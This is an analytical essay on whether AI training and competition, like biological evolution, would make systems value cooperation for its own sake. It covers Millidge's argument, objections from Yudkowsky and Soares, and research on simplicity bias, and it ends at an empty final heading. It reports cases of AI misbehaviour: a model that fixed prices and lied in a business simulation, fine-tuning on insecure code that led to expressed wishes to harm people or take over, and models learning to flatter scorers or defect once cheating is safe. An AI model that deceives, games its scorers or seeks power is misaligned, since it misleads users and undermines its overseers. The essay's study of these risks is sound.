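# How biological evolution differs from AI training and competition as a source of cooperative values

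## How selection can make cooperation valued for itself, and how AI systems are trained

People often cooperate because they care about a friend, a fair division, or a promise that nobody would catch them breaking. Evolutionary biologists have spent decades explaining how such caring could spread when each act of help puts the helper at a disadvantage. They mostly argue that it spread because cooperation was useful. Under certain conditions, people who cooperated did better than people who did not, and left descendants with similar dispositions. Companies now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems that negotiate, write software and work alongside people and one another, and cooperation is often useful in this work too. If evolution turned useful cooperation into sincere caring, would AI development do the same?

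An agent values something *intrinsically* when it cares about that thing for its own sake, and *instrumentally* when it pursues the thing only as a means to something else. For example, two merchants might both keep their contracts, one because a reputation for cheating costs money and the other because they care about honesty. They may behave the same way for years, but once cheating becomes safe, the first merchant no longer has a reason to keep their contracts.

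### Why a trait spread, and what moves the individual

Evolutionary theory can explain why a disposition became common in a population, but that reason need not match the motives of the individuals that have it. Biologists' vocabulary makes this easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines an altruistic act as one that lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another's, whatever the actor intends. A sterile worker ant is as altruistic as an animal can be in this sense, though it presumably intends nothing.

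In human friendship, the motive for helping can differ from the evolutionary reason for it. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, start from the complaint that banks lend only to people who do not need the money. Similarly, an ancestral forager who fell ill was the worst credit risk just when she most needed help, and a partner who kept strict accounts would have done better to abandon her. Tooby and Cosmides propose that foragers could avoid this by becoming hard to replace. If a forager supplies something that nobody else nearby can, her partner has a stake in her survival, and that stake makes the partner valuable to her in turn. People also have time for only a few close friends, so the main danger is being replaced by better company, more than being cheated over a single favour. These pressures favour being an excellent friend,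 and Tooby and Cosmides conclude that we should expect people to take spontaneous pleasure in helping their friends without looking for a return.

On this account, the pleasure exists because helping benefited those who helped, but the person who feels it is not calculating that benefit. Tooby and Cosmides reject the cynical view that warm talk about friendship merely hides the fact that friends are keeping track of favours. They argue that people openly take turns doing favours when trust is low, so a friend who insists on repaying a favour at once seems to imply that the friendship is weak. This is a fair observation about ordinary life, but they knew of no experiments aimed specifically at the traits their theory predicts, such as the wish to be irreplaceable.

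Guilt may work in a similar way. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) lists gratitude, sympathy, friendship and aspects of guilt as adaptations that regulate the exchange of favours. Someone who feels guilty after cheating has a motive to make amends, even without working out that this protects a valuable relationship.

None of this makes sincere caring inevitable. A creature that could foresee every consequence might do equally well by helping its friends for purely instrumental reasons. Helpful behavior spread because it was useful, but some further fact must explain why it spread through caring.

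### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why cooperation needs explaining. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game around 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*, a guide to the computer contests that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row.

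| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see this. Both players can reason this way, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. In a single anonymous encounter, nothing else affects the choice, because there is no later round in which to retaliate and no onlooker to impress.

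The trap also applies to creatures that don't reason. Suppose the payoffs are numbers of offspring, each creature inherits a fixed strategy, and pairs form at random in a population where a fraction *x* cooperates. A cooperator averages 3*x* offspring and a defector averages 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. The defector always has 1 + *x* more offspring on average, so the fraction of cooperators shrinks. Cooperation can last only if something changes who meets whom or what happens afterwards.

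Biologists have worked out several such mechanisms, and three recur throughout the debate about AI.

- **Kin selection** favours help to relatives, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. In its simplest form the rule is that helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness (one half for full siblings).
- **Direct reciprocity** operates when the same two individuals meet repeatedly, so that, in the terms of the review *Human cooperation* (2013), cooperating today can earn a partner's cooperation in the future. With the payoffs above, a partner who cooperates until cheated makes constant defection a losing policy once the chance of another round exceeds one half.
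- **Reputation**, or indirect reciprocity, extends this to third parties: people treat an individual according to how that individual has treated others.

All three mechanisms reward behavior, whatever the motive. Someone who values cooperation for itself and someone who cooperates only for personal gain can both benefit from a repeated game, as long as the second person never fails to cooperate.

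### What natural selection requires

Whether AI systems undergo natural selection depends on what the term covers. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the statement that most later writers use. It has three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness).
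3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in this respect (heredity).

Where all three conditions hold, the population evolves. Lewontin stressed how little the conditions require. Inheritance can run through genes or culture. Resources need not be scarce, since two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster. In his starkest example, which involves no organisms, Sol Spiegelman's group mixed strands of RNA, a molecule that can serve as a template for its own copying, with a copying enzyme and chemical building blocks. Copying mistakes produced variants. When the mixture also contained a substance that hindered copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, the original would multiply about a thousandfold in 41 minutes and the mutant nearly 1.5 millionfold.

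The philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions leave open where the variation comes from and who or what does the selecting. A breeder choosing among puppies meets them as fully as a harsh winter does. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. Most computer viruses, for instance, reproduce abundantly but do not mutate, so they evolve little. The kind of character that results therefore depends on which variants arise and what makes them succeed, not just on whether the conditions are met.

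### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems at issue are built on language models. A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, to calculate from a given text the probability of every possible next word or word fragment. Developers usually build one in the following stages, though they mix and repeat them.

A language model is first trained to predict human text. Its weights start as random numbers. The developer feeds in a very large body of writing, and at each point the network assigns probabilities to what comes next. A formula converts the probability given to the true next word into an error, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The training program then calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would reduce the error, and makes that change. This is *gradient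 descent*, and a training run repeats it a vast number of times. The finished network can continue text in many voices, including generous and spiteful ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained on human data can pick up human biases, and that some human tendencies, such as vengefulness and seeing negotiations as zero-sum, could worsen conflict, while other human patterns of thought could reduce it.

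**Demonstrations and preferences.** Next the developer trains the model to predict examples of good replies, written by people or by other models. People, or models following written guidelines, also compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The developer can use these choices to train a second network that gives higher scores to the kind of reply raters prefer, and then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. This rewards replies that look good to the rater, so a considerate reply and a skilful imitation of one can earn the same score.

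In **reinforcement learning on tasks**, the model attempts problems whose results a program can check, such as writing software that must pass tests. It makes many attempts, with some randomness in each, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to higher scores. The attempts involve trial and error, but the changes to the weights are directed, because the scores determine which way they move.

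**Choosing what to release.** Developers end up with several candidate models, or several saved versions of one model. They test these for ability, cost and behaviour, then release some, train others further and drop the rest.

A released model's weights are stored in a file, and every copy is identical. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can therefore spread the cost of one training run over millions of running instances. Two instances may still behave differently because they receive different instructions and have different histories, but their weights don't differ the way siblings' genes do.

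### Three processes under one name

People who say that AI systems "evolve" may mean gradient descent within one training run, developers' choice among models, or competition among systems already in use. Hammond and colleagues use the phrase "selection pressure" for all three, and consider gradient descent the most salient in building today's strongest systems. Their usage is reasonable if selection means whatever shapes a system's behaviour, but it is much broader than Lewontin's.

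Gradient descent ordinarily adjusts a single set of weights step by step, with no population of rivals leaving different numbers of offspring. Hammond and colleagues therefore compare it to the growth of an individual organism, and they compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to evolution. The comparison with growth is accurate in that a single individual changes, but it is less exact about where the design comes from. An embryo grows from a genome that selection has already shaped, and some writers think the genome's small capacity helped make humans kind. A new network starts from random numbers, so training has to supply nearly all of its design.

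Developers' choice among models comes much closer to Lewontin's three conditions. Candidate models differ, and developers keep some of them and reuse their weights, data or training methods in successors. But developers choose with purposes and some foresight. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, because people control which systems "reproduce". They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly varied copies of itself.

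When deployed systems compete, customers also select among them, rewarding some products and abandoning others for reasons that no developer fully controls. Product lines have ancestors and descendants, as animals do, but Boudry and Friederich stress that these lines become tangled when companies borrow ideas from one another. A successful trait can appear in a competitor's model even if no weights were copied.

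Training, the developer's choice among candidates and market competition can favour different dispositions. A company might train an agent to negotiate purchases. Gradient descent makes behaviour that scored well more likely, so if bluffing scored well, the agent becomes more likely to bluff, whether or not any engineer notices. The company then compares its candidates and may discard one that lied to its test partners. After release, customers may switch to a rival whose agent wins bigger discounts. A disposition to deal fairly could be disfavoured in training, favoured in the company's review and disfavoured again in the market. Anyone who claims that AI development favours caring, or selfishness, has to specify which of these processes they mean.

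### The conditions side by side

Evolutionary accounts of human caring depend on more than Lewontin's three conditions. One further condition is that people can partly read each other's minds, because a sincere cooperator gains from sincerity only if others can sometimes recognize it. Another is that a strong person may one day be weak, and so has a reason to accept rules that protect the weak. The table pairs seven such conditions with their closest counterparts in AI development, but does not show how close the resemblance is.

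| Condition | What evolution supplied | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blind variation | Mutations and new gene combinations that arise without regard to their usefulness | Random starting weights; random differences between attempts in reinforcement learning; changes that engineers design on purpose |
| Many generations | Small changes that accumulate over thousands of lifetimes | Very many gradient steps within a run; a short series of released models |
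| Inheritance | Genes passed on with occasional errors; norms learned from parents and neighbours | Exact copies of weights; data and methods reused within and between companies; human writing as training material |
| Partly readable minds | Faces, voices and past conduct that reveal motives imperfectly | Behavioural tests; the reasoning a model writes out; inspection of its weights and internal activity |
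| Rough parity | No individual able to overpower the coalition that the others could form | The balance of ability and computing power among AI systems, their developers and everyone else |
| Changing roles | Strong or lucky people who later become ill, old or poor | One model acting as buyer, seller, assistant or supervisor in different tasks; newer models replacing older ones |
| Persistent rivals | Neighbouring people and groups that remain for generations | Competing developers and their successive models; deployed systems that meet repeatedly |

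## The view that competing AI systems would come to value cooperation

If many AI systems compete and none dominates, they might come to value cooperation for much the same reasons people did. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the fullest case for this view in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026).

Millidge was answering a fear that he traces to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. AI systems can copy themselves quickly, so their numbers might grow until there are barely enough resources to sustain them, a state known as Malthusian competition. Systems that spent resources on anything other than their own growth, such as helping people, would then expand more slowly than systems that didn't, and whatever values their makers had given them would disappear. Millidge says in a companion essay, *AI Monotheism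 vs AI Polytheism* (2026), that he has made this argument himself.

### Why one type need not take over

Millidge first replies that harsh competition does not always produce a single winner, and gives plankton as an example. Plankton live on sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, and they compete about as harshly as anything alive, yet the ocean contains a huge variety of them. Millidge gives several reasons for this variety. Extra investment in any one ability brings diminishing returns, and energy spent on one ability is not available for another, so organisms specialise. Each new species also creates openings for others that can live on it or beside it.

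The main reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When a species spreads, other species gain by evolving ways to counter it, and its advantage shrinks. Suppose one type of plankton leaves 1.2 − 0.4*p* descendants for every one that its rivals leave, where *p* is its share of the population. It spreads while it is rare, because it leaves almost 1.2, but at a share of three quarters it leaves 0.9 and declines. The population settles at *p* = 0.5, where the type and its rivals do equally well. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against anyone who looks likely to take over.

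This is a good answer to the fear that everything will become the same, but it is little evidence about values, which, as Millidge grants, plankton presumably lack. A varied population could consist entirely of different kinds of selfish agent. Frequency dependence can also favour whatever is already common, which matters particularly for cooperation. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, some players might always defect, while others cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. Two copiers earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When a copier meets a defector, the copier earns 9 and the defector 14. If pairs form at random, copiers do better on average than defectors only when they make up more than one seventeenth of the population. Below that share they die out, even though everyone would be better off in a population of copiers.

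### How competition could produce values

Millidge thinks that human values came from the same kind of competition. People who fight alone lose to a group whose members help one another, so cooperation is a strong competitive strategy. But members can gain by taking help and giving none, and the group will last only if it can deter these cheats. Millidge sees many human feelings as ways to do this. Anger moves people to punish cheats. Envy makes people resist anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Affection is useful more directly, because an animal with friends has help when it is in trouble.

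Other mammals seem to share many of these drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Millidge concludes that cooperation does not depend on anything unique to humans, and that a society of AI systems might develop similar arrangements. These could include something like liberalism, which he sees as a social technology that lets people with different beliefs work together.

Ideals such as duty, charity and justice need a further step, because nobody is born with them. Millidge argues that societies put what they had learned about cooperation into words and taught it to children, and that each generation made the ideas more abstract. Language models learn from the resulting writing, so they already grasp these ideals well.

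A model that learns cooperative values from human writing does not need to rediscover them by competing with other AI systems, though competition could still erode them. A model can also understand a value without holding it, so training still has to give that value priority. In earlier comments on the forum LessWrong, under the name beren, Millidge argued that this is all training has to do, since the model already contains the concepts and developers don't have to specify human values from scratch.

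### Values as stored shortcuts

Millidge does not claim that competition produces such values everywhere. He lists six conditions:

- Many agents have roughly equal power.
- Both sides can gain from dealing with each other.
- Cheating and deception are possible, and agents need ways to prevent them.
- Agents remember how others behaved, and reputations spread.
- Agents can communicate well enough to make agreements.
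- Agents have limited computing power.

Most of these help to explain why cooperation would benefit agents. The limit on computing power helps to explain why agents would have values rather than just a good strategy. An agent that could foresee every consequence would work out in each case whether stealing would benefit it. People don't have the computing power to do this, so they follow a general rule against stealing, which Millidge describes as a distilled form of the underlying game theory. Theft usually goes badly because other people retaliate, and people who follow the rule don't have to work this out each time.

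A rule like this will sometimes be wrong, in the sense that breaking it would have paid. It is worth storing when these errors cost less than calculating every case. Suppose that breaking a promise would pay in a fraction *e* of cases, with an average gain of *g*. Someone who always keeps promises gives up *eg* per promise. Someone who decides case by case spends *k* on each decision and also makes mistakes. With probability *q* they break a promise that they should have kept, and lose *m*. If they otherwise find every profitable exception, the rule is better when

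*eg* < *k* + *qm*.

If breaking a promise would bring a gain of 10 in one case out of fifty, an agent that always keeps its promises forgoes an average of 0.2 per promise. If deciding case by case takes effort worth 0.5 each time, the agent does better to follow the rule. A faster agent that needs only 0.05 of effort and never makes a mistake should drop the rule. But if that agent wrongly breaks one promise in a hundred and loses 30 each time, its effort and mistakes add up to 0.35 per promise, and the rule is better again. Fast computation therefore makes rules obsolete only if the agent is also very good at predicting how others will react.

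Whether the rule is better than calculating also depends on the stakes. If the gain from a profitable betrayal rises from 10 to 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the agent loses 2 per promise by following the rule, so calculating is better. An agent that kept promises only because the rule was better than calculating might keep small ones out of habit but calculate whether to keep large ones, where its partners would most need to rely on it.

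In earlier comments as beren, Millidge connects this to how developers build AI systems. Models usually learn shortcuts that tend to earn reward, without reasoning about reward at all. Agents like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, combine such shortcuts with a search through possible moves. Millidge expects AI systems to develop in this direction and thinks most of the danger lies there. But he also argues that planning far ahead takes a lot of computation and is hard to train, so most systems won't do it unless their task requires it. If so, many AI systems would keep relying on shortcuts even after developers could build ones that calculate instead.

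### How AI systems could miss the conditions

Millidge gives five reasons why AI systems might not meet his conditions.

- One system might become so powerful that it gained little by cooperating. Millidge adds that being stronger than any single rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together.
- AI systems might be able to read one another's internal states so well that deception became impossible. Values that exist to prevent cheating would then have no purpose.
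- Two AI systems might merge instead of trading, and pursue a combination of their goals. Economics and game theory mostly assume that agents stay separate.
- AI systems could live indefinitely and pursue a single goal over very long periods. A system that cared only about paper clips and one that cared only about staplers would have less to trade than two people who each want many things.
- AI systems might have enough computing power to work out exactly when to defect, and so never need general rules.

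The item about long horizons seems to combine caring about the distant future with having a single goal that conflicts with everyone else's, and these have opposite effects on cooperation. Caring about the distant future normally helps, because an agent that cheats today loses more later, and Millidge says so elsewhere in the talk. The conflicting goal causes the difficulty, but even then the two systems could both gain by avoiding a damaging fight and dividing the available metal.

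Cooperation would continue even with perfect monitoring, merging and unlimited calculation. Millidge thinks that AI systems might cooperate far more than people do, because they could share internal states directly and remember every past betrayal. He gives the example of a pharaoh who must send a general to conquer new land and risks that general overthrowing him. An AI system could send a copy of itself instead. In such a world there might be hardly any defection, and much that we would recognise as civilisation, but the AI systems would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean. They would keep calculating the best time to defect, though they might never find it worthwhile.

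Cooperation on this scale could also end the competition that produced it. If joining a merged mind is always better than staying outside, the AI systems eventually become one, and Millidge accepts that this may happen. He hopes that such a mind would have broader values than one that had conquered its rivals, because it would have had to offer each new member something it cared about. A commenter on the talk thought merging required less than that. A mind devoted to paper clips could absorb a weaker one devoted to staples by giving staples one per cent of its concern, and both might prefer this to staying apart, though neither would have come to value anything new.

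### Objections to the argument

Readers raised several objections in the discussion under the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. One commenter argued that Millidge conflates two distinctions. One is whether an agent values friendship intrinsically or instrumentally. The other is whether an agent that values it instrumentally calculates the benefits afresh each time or follows a habit it formed earlier. Storing the result of a calculation as a habit does not make the agent value friendship intrinsically.

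The commenter argues that it doesn't take great intelligence to drop a habit that has stopped working. As a child, they learned to ask their parents for lifts, and stopped almost as soon as this was no longer useful. People who have used one kind of appointment calendar for years will switch when somebody shows them a better one. An agent that cooperates out of habit might therefore take slightly longer to betray a partner than one that calculates each time whether to cooperate, but neither would be a friend.

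I'd be wrong to treat every stored disposition as a habit of this sort, however.

Evolution built human affection into the genome, where nobody can revise it by thinking, and people often go on loving friends who are no longer useful. A trained model's dispositions are less fixed than human affection but harder to discard than a convention such as a calendar. The model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, but it may be able to reason its way around a disposition, and its developers can retrain it. The argument from computing costs does not establish whether the fixed weights matter more than these two ways of changing the model's behavior.

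The same commenter doubted that friendship, play and curiosity are the best ways to compete, even if they are better than nothing. The commenter compared the idea to a suggestion by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that an AI with the goal of compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Science does help with compression, but such an AI would do far better by building a device that produces encrypted strings of zeros and then reveals the key, after which the data compress to almost nothing. Similarly, affection may help an animal compete, but an AI system might do better by running a copy of itself on every chip it can get and cooperating only where it sees an advantage. Another commenter thought evolution could have given even humans' ancestors quite different social instincts. Others replied that a drive like affection could work in somewhat different ways, but that some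 version of it would still stabilise cooperation.

A commenter also objected that no natural force reliably produces goodness. Millidge had argued in the talk that *slack*, meaning spare resources that let an agent depart from the most competitive behaviour, mostly leads to aimless drift. The commenter agreed, but saw no reason to expect better from competition. Millidge largely accepted this, replying that competition "can produce goodness", and did so in human evolution, but not always or systematically. He still thought that many different starting points might lead to cooperation, but granted that this cooperation need not include humans or lead to values we think of as good.

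What may matter most to people is whether the cooperation would include them. One commenter could imagine an economy of machines with reputations, coalitions and something like affection, but saw no good reason to expect it to include humans. Corporations already have reputations and make agreements, which is useful, but the commenter would see no value in a world that contained only corporations. Another commenter pointed out that human kindness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

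Millidge's own conditions support this worry. The first on his list is rough equality of power, which humans might not have in a world of much faster and more numerous AI systems. He says he has no good answers but makes some suggestions. Developers could align as many AI systems as possible, so that the aligned ones can band together against the rest. They could also give different systems different values, as long as what those values have in common is good for humans. His most ambitious proposal is to connect human brains directly to computers, so that people could communicate with AI systems at closer to their speed and take part in their society.

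## The view that human kindness depended on limits AI training does not share

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI systems would become kind even if developers could reproduce the pressures our ancestors faced. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. Its online supplement compares evolution with AI training at length, mainly in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* and *Human Values Are Contingent*.

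Like Millidge, they think that kindness helped early humans gain allies, but they think other designs could have had the same effect. Robot arms work well with metal and electricity, though someone who had seen only biological arms might expect them to need soft skin and something like blood, since a human arm fails without them. On this view, humans are kind partly because kindness was easy for evolution to build, and an AI system could get the same benefits another way.

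### Using one's own brain to understand others

People often wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this reaction began as a side effect of predicting other people, though they expect the true history was more complicated. Our ancestors needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains were hard to predict, but they worked much like our ancestors' own, so our ancestors could pretend to be the other person and see what they themselves would think. This pretending also affected their own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little.

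A neural network can't begin this way, because its weights start as random numbers and it has no toes, no pain signals and nothing resembling a human brain. It has to learn from text that stubbing a toe hurts, and it can learn this without caring that anyone is hurt.

The contrast is weaker once the network has learned from a large amount of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, describes evidence that language models represent their assistant character with the same internal features they use for people and fictional characters in text. Early humans used their own brains to understand others, whereas a language model learns from descriptions of others first, and these supply the material for the assistant. Both cases involve some overlap between self and other, but such overlap can exist without sympathy, as when a con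 artist understands a victim's feelings very well. Human empathy affects behaviour because imagining someone else's pain is unpleasant, and shared features alone don't establish that anything similar happens in a language model.

An AI system dealing with a copy of itself could do something closer to what early humans did. Because the two have identical weights, one could predict the other by working out what it would do itself. If empathy does come from this kind of similarity, an AI system's empathy might extend to its copies more easily than to people.

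### A small genome and a large brain

Human DNA contains about 3 billion bases, each one of four chemical letters. Each letter takes two bits to specify, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, 1,080 times as much as the genome. Neither figure measures useful information exactly, because much of our DNA is repetitive and may do nothing, and a network can often lose many of its parameters with little effect.

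The genome has to produce a brain from these 750 megabytes, so it can't list what to do in every social situation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this favoured real friendship. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. A genome could in principle have produced this appearance with a detailed guide to when to help and when to fake it, covering every sort of partner, witness and temptation, but it was much simpler to build people who liked their friends. In an earlier essay, *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, Yudkowsky also says that people try to tell true friends from fair-weather ones, and that someone with loyal friends is a much more dangerous opponent than someone whose allies leave when trouble comes.

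Evolution also adds information to the genome slowly, because selection works only through differences in who reproduces. If each couple has eight children and two survive to have children of their own, selecting that quarter conveys at most two bits of information. The real figure is lower, since many deaths are bad luck unrelated to genes. Yudkowsky and Soares put the limit for our ancestors at a handful of bits per generation, and cite the biologist George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) for bounds of this kind.

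Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At two bits per generation, selection could have added 480,000 bits since then, or 60 kilobytes, which is roughly ten thousand words of plain text. The estimate is crude, and sexual reproduction may raise the limit considerably, because it shuffles genes and lets selection act on many at once. But it suggests that whatever made humans kinder than that ancestor required few genetic instructions.

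Gradient descent can absorb information much faster than selection, because every batch of text changes every parameter. If a batch contains a million word fragments and the model gives each a probability of one half, the batch contains a million bits that the model did not predict. Even if training retains only a tiny fraction of them, the model gains far more information from one batch than a genome gains from one generation of selection. A network can therefore hold the long guide to faking friendship that a genome could not.

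The small size of the genome helps to explain why people have general dispositions instead of detailed scripts, but it doesn't explain why some of those dispositions are kind. People learn most of what they know about one another after birth, so the genome never needed to contain a guide to lying. A small genome could have built a brain that learned quickly and cared only about its owner's success, because that takes few instructions too.

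### Looking honest before being able to lie well

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Selfishness takes few instructions, but it works well only in a brain that can tell what is to its advantage.

In the earlier example about promises, someone who always kept them gave up an average of 0.2 per promise. Suppose an ancestor instead judged each case, wrongly broke one promise in five, and lost 30 each time. The ancestor would lose an average of 6 per promise through these mistakes, so keeping every promise would be much better. A cleverer descendant who made this mistake once in a thousand promises would lose an average of only 0.03, and might do better by judging each case. But by then genes for honest feelings would already be widespread, and selection would take many generations to remove them. Other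 people would also have become better at catching liars.

On this account, kindness is partly left over from a time when our ancestors could not calculate well. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Evolution might have given them exact instincts about kinship, so they helped someone who shared 50 per cent of their ancestry more than someone who shared 12.5 per cent. The aliens might form other alliances only by explicit agreement, and never develop the general goodwill that in humans grew out of friendship, romance and family love.

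Language models learn in a different order, starting with predicting human writing, which includes accounts of successful fraud and hard bargaining, and novels narrated by liars. By the time a developer starts to reward honest answers, the network already contains detailed patterns of deception. For example, Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was told to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. That instruction gave it a reason to cheat, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it would do without such a reason.

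Gradient descent weakens an honest disposition when dishonest behaviour earns a higher score, not simply because a model becomes more capable. If the people or programs that score a model's answers catch nearly all its lies, a clever model gains no more from lying than a simple one. But developers keep training models as they become more capable, so any lies that are rewarded can reshape a disposition that formed earlier. Natural selection had much less time to reshape human dispositions after humans became clever.

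### Whether gradient descent prefers simple solutions

A network with room for a complicated policy might still learn a simple one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, but think that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly. Recent work suggests that the strength of gradient descent's bias, which researchers call *simplicity bias*, depends heavily on the data and the training method.

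Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A rule has a total cost of

*L* + *Nd*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples and *d* is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. Suppose that a rule of constant honesty takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.01 bits per example, because it misses the few cases in which a lie scored better. A rule that includes all these exceptions takes 1,100 bits and wastes nothing. The honest rule is cheaper for up to 100,000 examples, and beyond that the rule with exceptions is cheaper.

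Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's shape was the dependable clue, while its colour was a simpler one that would mislead the network in new surroundings. Each image also had a small watermark, which helped only a network that had memorised many different patterns. The theory predicts that networks choosing between shape and colour will rely on colour when they have little data and switch to shape as the data increase, and that networks choosing between shape and the watermark will start with shape and may later switch to the watermark. The networks' choices matched these predictions.

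Sorting digits is very different from training an assistant, but the formula helps show which factors would matter. Companies train on enormous amounts of data, which makes it possible to learn complicated rules. But a rule that allows lying when it raises the score does better than an honest rule only on examples where lying scored higher. If those examples are very rare, *d* is close to zero, and the honest rule can remain even after a huge amount of training.

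A larger network does not necessarily learn more complicated rules either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that larger networks seem to have an additional bias towards simplicity, even though they can represent more. These findings make it harder to infer from a network's size alone, even at 810 gigabytes, that it would be friendly only when it calculated a benefit.

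But developers could also lose the bias towards simple rules by changing the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer algorithm. In a simplified kind of network, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then adds weaker ones one at a time. A pattern one tenth as strong takes about ten times as long to learn. The idealised version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed. Engineers who switched algorithms to save time might therefore remove the bias without considering the effect on honesty.

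Even a strong preference for simplicity wouldn't guarantee kindness. "Flatter the scorer" is also a simple rule, and if scorers are easy to flatter, it may fit the training data better than honesty does.

### Whether human writing passes on human values

One objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that language models don't have to evolve kindness, because they learn from people who already have it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model can predict what a friendly person would write without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person would write without becoming drunk. They compare a language model to a mind in a sealed box that is given trillions of examples of conversation between aliens and has to predict what comes next. The mind might become very good at predicting the aliens while remaining quite unlike them.

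Marks and colleagues agree that the network and the characters it imitates are different things. In their account, a model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, whose traits largely explain the system's behavior. If they are right, the network doesn't need to be friendly in any deeper sense, as long as the friendly character determines how it behaves.

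Experiments give this account some support. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, and the model seems to have learned the whole character. This broader change did not occur when the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Models thus seem to learn from human writing groups of traits that tend to occur together in people, and some of these groups are vicious. Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, also found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the early training text led to a better-behaved assistant.

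It is harder to tell whether anything besides the character affects behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from a network that is like an operating system, running the character with no aims of its own, to one that is like an alien creature wearing the character as a mask. The second is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a text in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the model would calculate a dice probability, and if it landed tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, the same network before its assistant training usually gave the two results about equal probability. The assistant's preferences therefore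 influenced what the model wrote in the user's part of the text. The preferences might be deeply ingrained, or something outside the character might have been pursuing them, and Marks and colleagues don't think their experiments settle which.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares set aside millions of daily conversations with AI models in favour of a theoretical comparison with evolution. Those conversations are evidence against the idea that models are generally hostile, but they are weaker evidence about motives, because a model that was friendly only while friendliness was useful to it would also behave well in most of them.

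Even a model that absorbed some human values might not treat people well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI system that slightly wants free people to get what they want. They expect its other preferences to distort this one, much as people who love nature might still remove its most painful parasites if they could. Such a system might preserve humans but alter them to suit itself. This argument is about what a superintelligence would do with its values, so it leaves open whether a less powerful system could care about cooperation for its own sake.

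### The argument from contraception

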